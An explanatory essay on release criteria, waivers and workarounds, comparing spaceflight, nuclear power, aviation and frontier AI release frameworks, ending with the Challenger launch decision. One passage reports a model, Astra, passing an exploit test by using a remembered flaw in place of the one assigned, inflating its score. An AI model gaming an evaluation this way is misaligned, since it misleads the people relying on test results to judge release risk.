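# Written Release Criteria and Unofficial Workarounds in Safety-Critical Release Decisions

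## What is a release decision, and what are written criteria for?

A release decision is a decision about whether to let a system be launched, operated, sold or used under stated conditions. Mission managers make one before a spacecraft launches, and health authorities make one before a new procedure reaches patients. *System Engineering the Mission Critical Software Release Decision* (Woods, 2010) deals with the version most engineers know, in which a team hands critical software over to the customer. Besides approving or refusing release, whoever decides can delay it, limit who may use the system, or demand more safeguards (measures that reduce the chance or scale of harm).

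Many organisations decide informally when to release a system. Woods lists several common methods, including leaving it to a "Bunch Of Guys Sitting Around a Table", giving in to whoever complains the loudest, and going by the schedule. The alternative is to write down release criteria beforehand, which are the conditions the system must meet.

Developers of frontier AI models now face the same decision. A frontier model is trained on very large amounts of data, can do many kinds of task, and is among the most capable models available. Its developer has to decide about release at least twice, because staff often use a new model before the public can, and a model can do damage from inside the company too. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (sandboxed research, use by employees, wider release), with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. According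 to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), outsiders know much less about how companies decide on staff use than about how they decide on public release.

### A pump and its paperwork

Suppose a company that makes acid pumps for factories has a written rule that a pump can ship only if it leaks less than 2 millilitres an hour. That condition is a release criterion, and 2 millilitres an hour is its threshold, the value at which the criterion changes from met to unmet.

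Some thresholds instead mark the point where new duties begin. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, 2026). AI developers also write capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger safeguards.

Suppose a pump leaks 2.3 millilitres, more than its release criterion allows. The chief engineer could sign a waiver to ship it anyway to a customer who will stand it in a drip tray. A waiver is an official, recorded permission to proceed although a criterion is not met. NASA, the US space agency, uses "waiver" for permission given after a requirement is under formal control and "deviation" for permission given before. Under NASA's *NPR 8715.3E*, a set of agency safety requirements, everyone must comply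 unless they have formal relief, and requests for relief are a normal part of getting the requirements right. However, NASA's guidance on software requirements strongly discourages waivers that last until a long project is retired, because the risks they will create later are hard to analyse.

Or the technician could test the pump cold, knowing that this model leaks less when cold, and write down 1.9. Nobody has changed the rule or signed anything. This is a workaround, an unofficial way of getting past a rule or an obstacle. *Workarounds as Generative Mechanisms* observes that organisations rarely acknowledge such practices, though some later become official procedure. The word does not imply wrongdoing. If the printer on the test rig breaks and the technician copies the readings into a notebook, that is also a workaround, and it harms nobody. Alter's *Theory of Workarounds* uses a deliberately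 broad definition, with cases ranging from things people must do to get through an ordinary day to hazardous or illegal violations.

A reserved procedure is one that a rulebook refers to but leaves for later, or leaves to the discretion of named officials. For example, a customer might order a hydrogen pump when the rulebook has only the word "reserved" under "Pumps for hydrogen". The contents list of NASA's *GSFC-STD-1000*, a book of engineering rules, has numbered entries titled only "Reserved". The change log of another standard shows that NASA also uses the word where it has emptied a paragraph, in one case because the matter had moved to a different document. A reader therefore cannot tell from the word alone whether a rule has yet to be written or has been removed. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, says its release policy set out the early safety levels in detail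 but deliberately left the later ones largely undefined until the company knew more about the models they would cover.

Finally, the test rig may break, so that nobody knows how much a pump leaks. The pump then stays in the warehouse if the sales team has to show that it is under the limit, but ships if the safety engineer has to show that it is over. This duty to make the case is the burden of proof, and it determines what happens when the leak rate is unknown. The standard of proof is how strong the case must be, which might mean one reading on one pump or a month of readings on a hundred pumps.

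In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, Kaivanto (2025) distinguishes the burden of proof from the standard of proof by comparing versions of the precautionary principle. This principle holds that people should act against serious threats before the science is certain. The best-known version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, does not assign the burden of proof to anyone. A 1998 statement places it on whoever proposes the activity. A 2002 version adds a standard of proof by requiring the activity to wait until evidence shows that the damage will not occur. This is stricter than the criminal court standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt.

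### Limits, steps and judgements

The leak rate is a measured limit. Anyone with the right instrument can repeat the measurement and should get the same number. AI developers have written a few criteria like this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's condition for deployment, that the system answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries.

A rulebook can also require process steps, such as running every pump for 100 hours and having a second inspector sign the log. It is easy to check whether someone completed these steps, but they don't guarantee that the pump is good, because a bad pump can run for 100 hours and an inspector can sign without looking.

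The hydrogen pump has no agreed limit and no standard test, so the designer might write out the reasons for thinking it safe, attach the evidence, and try to convince a reviewer. This structured argument is called a safety case, and the criterion is that the reviewer judges it good enough.

Hale, Borys and Adams, in *Safety regulation*, sort rules along similar lines, into goals, rules about the process of managing risk, and detailed rules about actions or physical states. They count "submit a safety case" as a process rule. That fits the submission, but approval depends on whether a reviewer finds the argument convincing, and a company can submit a poor argument on time. They also show that even the most detailed rules leave room for interpretation. A rule that everyone on a construction site must wear an approved hard hat leaves open who approves the hats and whether the site includes the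 office. The pump's limit likewise leaves open the test temperature, whether the seals are new or worn, and how many pumps from each batch the technician tests. A measured limit therefore still depends on judgement, though somebody exercised most of that judgement earlier.

### Two ways of being wrong

The company can mistakenly ship a pump that will spray acid on somebody, or hold back one that would have worked. Tightening the limit from 2 millilitres to 1 makes the first mistake rarer and the second more common. Only a test that better separates good pumps from bad ones reduces both at once.

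The two mistakes also hurt different people. The worker with acid burns can be identified and can probably sue. When a sound pump is kept in the warehouse, the loss falls on a worker in some other factory who keeps using an older, leakier pump and never learns that a better one existed. *The Australian experiment*, a study of how Australia decided which surgical and diagnostic procedures to pay for, draws the same contrast. Approving a harmful procedure is an error that corrects itself because the victims can be traced, but the error of refusing a beneficial one persists because nobody can identify the victims.

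Outside surgery, it is optimistic to expect errors to correct themselves. An error does so only if the harm appears soon, someone can trace it to its cause, and withdrawing the product stops the harm. The last condition can fail when a developer lets the public download a model, because the developer cannot collect the copies afterwards.

Who decides therefore matters a good deal. Hale and colleagues argue that regulators can expect more blame for failing to prevent a new problem than for controlling an old one too heavily, which pushes regulators towards refusal. A pump company has the opposite incentive, because unsold pumps cost it money this month, while a leak would injure someone else's employee later, if at all.

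Kaivanto turns the balance into a ratio, dividing the expected loss from wrongly blocking something by the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. The rule is to block if the ratio is small enough, allow if it is large enough, and wait and monitor if it is in between. A pump company could roughly estimate both losses. Kaivanto doubts that anyone can credibly do so for general-purpose AI models, because they are general-purpose.

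### Why fix the limit early?

Suppose a pump due to ship on Friday leaks 2.1 millilitres an hour, and the truck is waiting. Without a written limit, the people in the room must decide how much leakage is acceptable when they all know which answer lets the truck leave. If the limit was set in January, when no particular pump was at stake, anyone who wants the truck to leave has to propose exceeding the limit, which is much more awkward to say aloud.

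Another reason to write criteria in advance is that, as in spaceflight, there may be no time to think when a problem occurs. *Apollo Experience Report* (Keyser, 1974) explains that NASA tried to settle before each flight who had the authority to act and what the action would be. About 80 percent of in-flight problems had a documented response. Crews and controllers solved the remaining 20 percent on the spot, using the reasoning they had practised while writing the rules. Keyser thought this less desirable because it left little or no time to test the solution in simulation. The 80 percent figure shows how often a plan existed, but how many flights would have gone worse without one is unknown.

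People at the bottom of the hierarchy most need a numerical limit. Hopkins argues in *Risk-management and rule-compliance* that general risk management gives very little guidance to whoever makes the final operational decision, and that organisations should translate it into rules for them where they can. The technician at the rig cannot work out the likelihood and severity of every possible acid burn in the time available, so someone else has to do that once and give the technician a limit.

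A written limit can also get an organisation to do work it might otherwise postpone. Anthropic hoped its policy would act as an "internal forcing function", and reports that it did. It says it built increasingly accurate input and output filters to meet its own standard for models that might help with chemical or biological weapons. This is Anthropic's assessment of itself, and the company might have built the filters anyway, but the mechanism is plausible.

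Written criteria also make departures visible. If the limit is 2 millilitres, shipping a pump at 2.3 requires a signed waiver, and someone can count the waivers a year later. NASA's *Waiver FAQs* treats waiver requests as feedback that helps the owner of a requirement judge whether it needs reassessing. Thirty waivers in a row might mean that the limit is too strict or that the pumps are getting worse, and the record gives someone a reason to investigate. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had departed from its own written policy in small ways, including taking three extra days over evaluations. It judged the risk minimal and decided that it needed both more flexibility and better tracking of compliance.

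Written criteria also let outsiders check a release decision. A customer with a measuring cylinder can check a criterion of 2 millilitres an hour, but not a statement like "we were comfortable with it". Some AI law now relies on such checks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* publicly describes how the company's practices correspond to a California transparency law and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Publication helps only so far as the text is specific enough for a reader to recognise a breach.

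### What if the limit is wrong?

An engineer who has since retired may have chosen the 2-millilitre figure for a different acid. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, officials reviewed the shuttle's waivers. SpaceNews reported that they removed hundreds because these referred to components no longer aboard, and hundreds more because they were impractical. One requirement from the 1970s called for a waiver for every piece of flight hardware that emits electromagnetic interference, which, one official pointed out, would include a wristwatch. Among so many waivers, an important one would not stand out.

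Limits can be incomplete as well as outdated. Hale and colleagues argue that the more specific a rule is, the more situations it fails to fit, and that obeying it is dangerous in some of them. When an accident happens even though no one broke a rule, the usual response is to add another rule, which makes the rulebook longer.

New dangers are even harder to cover with written criteria. A pump can pass its leak test but have a new kind of seal that catches fire, which nobody wrote a test for because the old seals never did. Ziosi and colleagues make a similar criticism of capability thresholds, which use a model's ability as a proxy for risk. They argue that these thresholds often neglect the circumstances that turn ability into harm, such as who the attackers are, and work poorly for risks that a model's performance does not reveal.

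It can be hard to tell whether even a sensible threshold has been met. This is rarely a problem with a measured quantity such as a leak rate, but Anthropic found its capability levels far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. In such cases, it applied the stricter safeguards.

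The 2005 accident at BP's Texas City refinery can be used to argue for either fixed rules or case-by-case judgement. Fifteen contractors died there after an on-site risk assessment had overridden a company rule requiring a distance of 350 feet, which seems to favour fixed rules. But *Consequence-based decision making in a risk-based regulated regime* asks whether the 350-foot rule was itself adequate.

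Without a limit, someone would still have to decide whether to ship the leaking pump. Hale and colleagues point out that where no rule comes from above, the people facing the risk have to make up their own at each moment. Much of the disagreement is about who sets the limit, how far in advance, and how hard it is to change once it proves wrong. Fixed limits look best where the hazard is familiar and the measurements are good. The case for judgement is strongest where the hazard is unfamiliar and the measurements are poor, but that is also where a person under pressure can most easily talk themselves into the convenient answer.

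### Who tests, who advises and who decides

In the pump factory, a technician measures the leak, a safety engineer makes a recommendation and the plant director decides. In a small firm, one person does all three, and the risk is that having promised a Friday shipment could influence how that person reads the gauge. Splitting the work also means that the engineer's advice is on file if the director ships against it.

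OpenAI has a similar chain. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) describes one set of reports on what a model can do and another on its safeguards. A Safety Advisory Group reads both, assesses the remaining risk and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can approve or reject that recommendation, and a board committee provides oversight. The group's members are leaders within the company that wants to release the model, and they cannot stop a release on their own.

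## How are release criteria written and applied in spaceflight, nuclear power, aviation and AI?

NASA, nuclear power companies and airlines divided up the work of testing, advising and deciding long before OpenAI existed. Each has had to settle who sets a limit, what analysis it comes from, who may depart from it, and what record is kept when someone does.

### Spaceflight

Launch commit criteria are the conditions that must hold during a countdown for the rocket to launch. They cover the rocket, the ground equipment and the weather. The engineers responsible for each system work out its limits from design calculations and tests, and the rocket programme's managers approve them.

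For Artemis I, an uncrewed test flight around the Moon in 2022, NASA set a limit of 4 percent on the concentration of leaked hydrogen around the connection where fuel enters the rocket. The limit comes almost directly from the concentration hydrogen needs to burn in air, which is about 4 percent. During fuelling on 3 September, the concentration rose well above the limit. Engineers tried several times to reseal the connection and failed, and the launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, called off the attempt. The rocket flew in November.

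Launch criteria also cover lightning. It struck Apollo 12 twice in the first minute after launch in 1969, and in 1987 a strike caused the loss of an Atlas-Centaur rocket and the military satellite it carried. A rocket and its exhaust plume can trigger lightning from clouds that would not have produced any on their own, so the rules restrict flight near several kinds of cloud, not just near thunderstorms. A panel of specialists in atmospheric electricity advises on these rules. Under one of the simpler ones, the launch team must wait 30 minutes after lightning within 10 nautical miles of the flight path, with listed exceptions. Military weather officers watch the conditions and report whether each criterion is met. In May 2020, with SpaceX's first astronaut crew aboard, the launch team stopped the countdown about 17 minutes before liftoff because the weather was still outside the limits. The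 crew launched three days later.

A countdown can check only what can be measured on launch day. NASA considers the rest at a flight readiness review, usually held a week or two earlier. The managers of each part of the mission, contractors, and engineering and safety officials go through open problems and waivers, then sign a certificate that the mission is ready or explain why they think it is not.

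In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because they were worried about foam breaking off the fuel tank, which had caused the loss of Columbia three years earlier. The NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They put their objections on record but did not appeal, because the crew of a damaged shuttle could have sheltered on the space station. Discovery flew safely, but this does not settle who was right, since a launch can be too risky and still be likely to succeed. Anyone can still find out who objected, why, and who took responsibility.

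Waivers follow a similar pattern. A launch director who wants to launch outside a launch commit criterion must take the problem to the mission management team, a panel of senior managers. More generally, NASA gives its engineering and safety officials a chain of command separate from the programmes they check. Before accepting a risk to people's safety, a programme manager needs those officials to agree that the risk is acceptable, and needs the people who will bear it, or their representative, to consent. The Discovery case shows the limit of this separation, because both chains of command end at the same administrator.

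### Nuclear power

The release decision for a nuclear reactor continues throughout its operation, because the operators may keep it running only while it meets the conditions in its technical specifications, which are part of the operating licence. Under the US rule 10 CFR 50.36, the power company proposes these specifications when it applies for the licence. It derives them from its safety analysis of what would happen in accidents such as a broken coolant pipe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reviews and approves them. The company must also submit its reasons for each specification, known as the bases, but these do not become part of the specifications.

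The most important specifications for daily running are the limiting conditions for operation, which the rule defines as the "lowest functional capability or performance levels of equipment required for safe operation". The rule requires one for an item if it detects serious deterioration of the reactor's cooling circuit, if it is a starting assumption in the accident analysis, if that analysis relies on it to stop or limit an accident, or if experience or a probabilistic risk study shows that it matters to public safety.

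The NRC's model specifications for Westinghouse pressurised water reactors set a real limit close to the acid pump's. They allow "1 gpm unidentified LEAKAGE" from the cooling circuit, which means one US gallon (about 3.8 litres) a minute from an unknown source. The limit rises to 10 gallons a minute when the operators know where the water is coming from. The specifications allow no leakage through the metal wall of the circuit itself.

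If unidentified leakage exceeds one gallon a minute, the operators have four hours to bring it back within the limit. If they can't, they must shut the reactor down within another six hours and have it cold within 36. A senior operator with an NRC licence, on shift in the control room, decides whether the leakage is over the limit and, if so, starts the four-hour count.

Other conditions allow more time. If one of a plant's two sets of emergency cooling pumps fails, the plant typically has 72 hours to repair it, on the reasoning that an accident in that time is unlikely and the other set would probably cope. Shutting down a reactor also has risks, so doing it immediately for every broken pump would not obviously be safer. Some plants now have NRC approval to calculate the allowed repair time for certain equipment from the state of the whole plant that day, up to 30 days. This reintroduces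 case-by-case judgement, but within a method and an upper limit that the regulator has approved.

A company that wants to run a plant outside its specifications must apply to the NRC to amend the licence or, when there is no time for that, ask it to hold off enforcing a specification for a short period. Operators may break a licence condition without asking only in an emergency, when they must act at once to protect the public and can see no adequate action that complies, and a licensed senior operator must approve the action first. The company must generally send the NRC a written report within 60 days if a plant completes a shutdown required by its specifications, or if the company discovers that the plant has been running in breach of them.

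The gallon-a-minute limit reflects what instruments could detect when it was set, as well as how much leakage is dangerous. The bases explain that one gallon a minute is a reasonable minimum for the plant's monitors to detect in a reasonable time. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking coolant had corroded a hole through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. The plant's unidentified leakage had stayed below the limit. The ban on leakage through the metal covered this case, but nobody could apply it without knowing where the water was coming from.

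### Aviation

An airliner has so many parts that one of them is often broken. Airlines use a minimum equipment list, which sets out in advance which items may be out of order, for how long, and on what conditions. This avoids grounding the aircraft for every fault or leaving the captain to argue about each one at the gate with passengers on board. Any safety equipment the list does not cover must work, and obviously essential parts such as the wings do not need to be listed.

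In the United States, the manufacturer proposes a master list for each type of aircraft, and a board at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews it. The board has to consider what happens if something else breaks, because an aircraft that is safe without one generator may not be safe if a second one fails. Each airline then writes its own list, which can be stricter than the master list but not looser, and the FAA approves that too.

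Most items fall into a repair category with a fixed deadline. The airline has three days to repair a category B item, ten for category C and 120 for category D, not counting the day of discovery. Each category A item has its own deadline. Operating conditions often apply too. For example, a Boeing 737 can generally fly for ten days with one of its two air-conditioning packs out of order, provided it stays at or below 25,000 feet. The packs also pressurise the cabin, and the altitude limit shortens the descent to breathable air if the remaining pack fails.

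When something breaks, the crew or a mechanic writes it in the aircraft's logbook. A mechanic carries out any procedure the list requires, such as locking a valve shut, and puts a label next to the affected control. Even when the list permits the flight, the captain can refuse the aircraft and has to consider how several permitted faults might combine with each other and with the weather.

Exceptions are limited. Many airlines have FAA authorisation to extend a category B or C repair deadline themselves, but they must tell the FAA promptly when they do. If a fault is not on the list, the airline must fix it or get a special permit to fly the aircraft, normally without passengers, to a place where it can be repaired.

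The list works best when the fault is what it appears to be. In August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 in Madrid had a temperature probe that was heating up on the ground, which it should only do in flight. The mechanic found that the list permitted flight with the probe's heater off, and disconnected it. The list did not prompt him to find out why the heater was on. The crew then tried to take off without extending the flaps, the alarm that should have warned them did not sound, and 154 people died in the crash. One electrical relay served both the probe heater and the alarm, though Spanish investigators could not establish for certain that it had failed.

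### AI: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers what the company calls severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Version 2 dates from April 2025, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. This section describes version 2 because OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still sorts its tests by that version's levels.

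OpenAI sets its own limits. For each of three areas (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research), staff describe how a model could lead to severe harm and write capability thresholds to match. The Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions. The two threshold levels are High and Critical. A model at the High level would make existing routes to severe harm significantly worse, and needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level would open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model has reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

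The thresholds are written in words and can't be measured directly. In biology, a model is rated High if it gives a novice "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. In AI research, a model is rated High if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024.

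So OpenAI uses substitutes it can measure. Before release, every model the framework covers goes through a set of automated tests. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score set in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the real threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best available tools. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because somebody may later find a better way to use the model.

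OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes a test for the AI research threshold that consists of 41 real bugs from the company's own experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05 percent (32 of 41), which OpenAI describes as below its indicative threshold for High. The card's text does not give the threshold's value next to the score, so a reader cannot tell whether Astra missed by one bug or by eight. It is also not obvious how many bugs a model would have to fix to match a mid-career engineer.

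The Safety Advisory Group receives the scores in a Capabilities Report, along with anything that might affect how to interpret them. The group can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deep dive, which might involve laboratory studies or testing by outside experts. The indicative thresholds do not bind the group. Under the framework, its conclusion also reflects a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, including the quality of the tests.

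There are sensible reasons to interpret test scores rather than apply a rigid rule. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking known software flaws, but OpenAI thinks the score may be inflated because the model had seen some of the flaws before. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different one, and used that. Under a rigid rule, this would have counted as a pass. But a group under pressure could use the same freedom to explain away an inconvenient score, and an outsider would struggle to distinguish that from a sound interpretation.

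If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a Safeguards Report. They list the ways the release could lead to severe harm, match each one with safeguards, and choose how to measure each safeguard's effectiveness and what level it must reach. They also estimate the remaining risk and note any gaps in the evidence. The group can then recommend release, ask for more tests of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and suggest stronger ones or a more limited release. The framework gives examples of suitable safeguards and tests but does not set how well they have to perform. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, argues that the framework is not much of a commitment because those passages generally do not state a level of assurance.

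The requirements that a threshold triggers also vary between areas. At the High level in biology, OpenAI requires tighter security and, before outside release, protection against misuse. At the High level in AI research, the framework's table requires only tighter security. According to the system card passages quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI determined in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first publicly released model at that level. OpenAI also strengthened its monitoring and alignment checks for that release, which the table does not require.

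The leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive picks, makes the final decision. It appoints the advisory group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms, and it can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can ask for reports, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary.

Most AI releases so far have ended in a routine finding and matching safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treats all three models in the family as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but none as High in AI research.

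OpenAI documents the reports and the group's decision and reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary, and the company publishes a system card, which may leave out sensitive details. Under its separate framework for California and EU law, OpenAI also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable changes would undermine that reasoning. This record resembles the bases for a reactor's specifications, except that no regulator has to approve it before the model is released.

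OpenAI's framework lets the company lower its own requirements in a capability area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it publicly, and it must remain more protective than the other developer. The rationale is that safeguards achieve less if people can get the same help from another model. Aviation and nuclear power have no equivalent provision. A competitor's lower standards would not permit an airline to fly with a broken altimeter, for example.

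### How does Google DeepMind's framework compare?

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has a similar structure but uses different terms. Its capability thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels, and its automated tests have alert thresholds that a model should trigger before it reaches one of those levels. When a model reaches a Critical Capability Level, staff write a safety case for releasing it, and an internal governance body must find that case adequate.

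Google DeepMind's framework has wider coverage than OpenAI's in one respect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a comparison of twelve developers by the research organisation SaferAI, found that only Google DeepMind covered all four risk areas it looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and AI research. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in version 2 and handles it through its usage policies. However, Google DeepMind commits to much less than OpenAI on who decides. SaferAI gave it 12 percent for risk governance, compared with OpenAI's 35 percent, and found that its framework relies more on discretionary phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

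### What did SaferAI find when it graded the frameworks?

In a study first published in December 2025, SaferAI graded the safety frameworks that twelve companies had published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers used 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governing the whole process. A framework scores 0 on a criterion it does not mention and 100 percent on one it meets in exemplary fashion. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more checked it for consistency.

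| Developer | Overall score | Risk governance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

The median overall score among the twelve companies is 18 percent. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent, so most could improve considerably without developing new practices. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on involving internal auditors.

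These scores are based on written documents, so a company with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. A company could also score well without following its document. SaferAI points out that xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite a commitment in its framework to share evaluation results. The criteria also cover whether a commitment exists but not whether it is adequate, so a developer could earn marks for a clear threshold set far too high. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its policy that SaferAI graded.

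The scoring also reflects a position on the main dispute. Phrases like "we may consider" score lower than "we will" because the researchers think frameworks should let outsiders check what a company does. Someone who believes firm commitments are premature for such a new technology would read some of the low scores as signs of honesty. That defence does not apply to governance, because a company can say who can stop a release without understanding its next model. Governance is also where the typical company falls furthest short of the best existing practice, with a median score of 20 percent against a possible 75.

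### Exactness, independence and departures

Spaceflight, nuclear power and aviation have much more exact limits than AI. Everyone interprets four percent hydrogen, a gallon a minute or ten days to fix an air-conditioning pack the same way, but people can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" assistance to a novice. This is partly because the older industries' hazards are easier to measure, and partly because their engineers have had decades of failures to learn from. Davis-Besse and Madrid show that exact limits can still fail to prevent accidents. But after both accidents, investigators could establish precisely what the rule had allowed, and that makes it easier to know what to fix than with a holistic judgement.

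In all four fields, the person who applies the limit on the day usually works for the organisation that wants to go ahead. Reactor operators work for the power company and captains work for the airline, but their employers cannot change the limit on their own, and nuclear plants also have NRC inspectors stationed on site. NASA falls somewhere between regulation and self-regulation, since it writes most of its own rules but separates the people who check from the people who build. OpenAI writes the thresholds, runs most of the tests, appoints the advisers and makes the decision. The main outside pressure on AI developers comes from new law. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, although SaferAI notes that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

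That uncertainty has a lot to do with how each field handles departures from its criteria. A reactor operator or an airline that goes outside its limits needs a named permission, usually with an expiry date, and the regulator finds out. NASA's waivers are signed. OpenAI's framework has a process for investigating breaches but no waiver procedure. It hardly needs one, because the leadership may hear the advisory group's advice and then accept whatever risk remains. The leadership could therefore release a model that the group had called unsafe without breaching the framework, and there would be no waiver to count.

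## What happens when no threshold has been written down?

A release criterion can be waived only if it has been written down. On the evening of 27 January 1986, NASA and a contractor argued for over two hours about whether it was too cold to launch the space shuttle Challenger. The NASA manager at the centre of the argument later testified that there had been nothing to waive. Challenger launched the next morning and broke apart after 73 seconds, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) reconstructed the decision from documents and testimony.

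### How the seals lost their backup

Each of the shuttle's two solid-fuel boosters was a stack of steel segments made by Morton Thiokol. Each booster had three "field joints", where workers connected segments at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The primary ring was meant to hold the seal, and the secondary ring was a backup.

In 1980 NASA classed the joint as Criticality 1R, meaning that its failure could destroy the shuttle but it had a backup (the R stands for redundant). Tests in 1982 convinced managers that the joint bent open as pressure rose and the secondary ring might then not seal, so NASA dropped the R that December. The joint no longer met a programme requirement that such systems be able to survive one failure, and a headquarters official waived the requirement in March 1983, a week before the next flight. The Commission found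 that managers at NASA and Thiokol still believed the backup would work in all but extreme cases. Some of their documents listed the joint as 1R long afterwards.

The designers had expected that hot gas would never touch the rings, but after the second flight, in 1981, inspectors found that it had eroded a primary ring by 0.053 inches. Thiokol calculated that this erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches. A ring with 0.095 inches missing still sealed in a laboratory test, so NASA accepted some erosion and kept flying. Then a flight in April 1985 came back with 0.171 inches gone from a primary ring in one of the nozzle joints, and that ring had never sealed.

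Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, responded with a launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or explained before each flight. He then waived the constraint for six flights in a row. The senior managers who approved launches knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, someone recorded the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called an error. Thiokol had requested the closure in December, while its engineers were still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked Brian Russell, one of those engineers, the reason for the request, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." The sociologist Diane Vaughan later built her theory of the normalisation of deviance on this history.

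### Which temperature limits existed?

None of these waivers set a minimum temperature for the seals. NASA did have a temperature range for the motor, 40 to 90°F, but people disagreed about what had to be within it. Mulloy took it to mean the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, called this asinine, because so much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even if the booster stood for hours at 100 below zero. He thought the range should apply to every part of the motor. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F, so on his reading the launch was outside the range.

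The launch commit criteria did not cover the temperature of the joints or the surface of the boosters. Between 7 and 9 a.m. on launch day, an ice inspection team took infrared readings of about 25°F on the left booster and about 8°F near the bottom of the right booster, which had the joint that later failed. The team did not report the readings, because no criterion covered them.

The criteria did include an advisory limit for weather in the part of the Atlantic where ships picked up the used boosters. At about 11:30 the night before, Mulloy telephoned the shuttle programme manager, Arnold Aldrich, to tell him that conditions were outside this limit and that NASA might lose some parachutes. He did not mention that Thiokol's engineers had just spent the evening arguing against the launch because of the seals, which had no written limit. He told the Commission that their concern had violated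 no launch commit criterion and was a matter for his own level of management.

### The night of 27 January

The engineers worried that the rubber rings would seal the booster's joints too slowly in the cold. The joints open slightly within a fraction of a second of ignition, and the rings have to follow the moving metal, but cold rubber is stiffer and follows more slowly. Roger Boisjoly, one of Thiokol's seal specialists, compared sealing a joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

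Thiokol recommended not launching unless the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or above, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. On that flight, in January 1985, hot gas had blown past the primary rings in two field joints and blackened the grease behind them.

NASA's managers disputed Thiokol's proposed minimum launch temperature. Someone on the call pointed out that gas had also got past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify the effect of cold when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy later said he objected because Thiokol wanted to "generate a new Launch Commit Criteria on the eve of launch" after 24 successful flights under the existing ones, and NASA might then be unable to launch until April.

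Mulloy had a point. Organisations set limits early so that people under pressure can't make up convenient ones, and this limit was at most a few hours old. Its only physical basis was that 53°F was the coldest temperature anyone had tried, and even McDonald could see why NASA disputed it. But a 53°F limit would not have stopped any of the 24 previous flights, and earlier that evening Thiokol had suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon, so a delay until April is hard to believe. The limit was also inconvenient for the people proposing it, who were telling a major customer something it did not want to hear.

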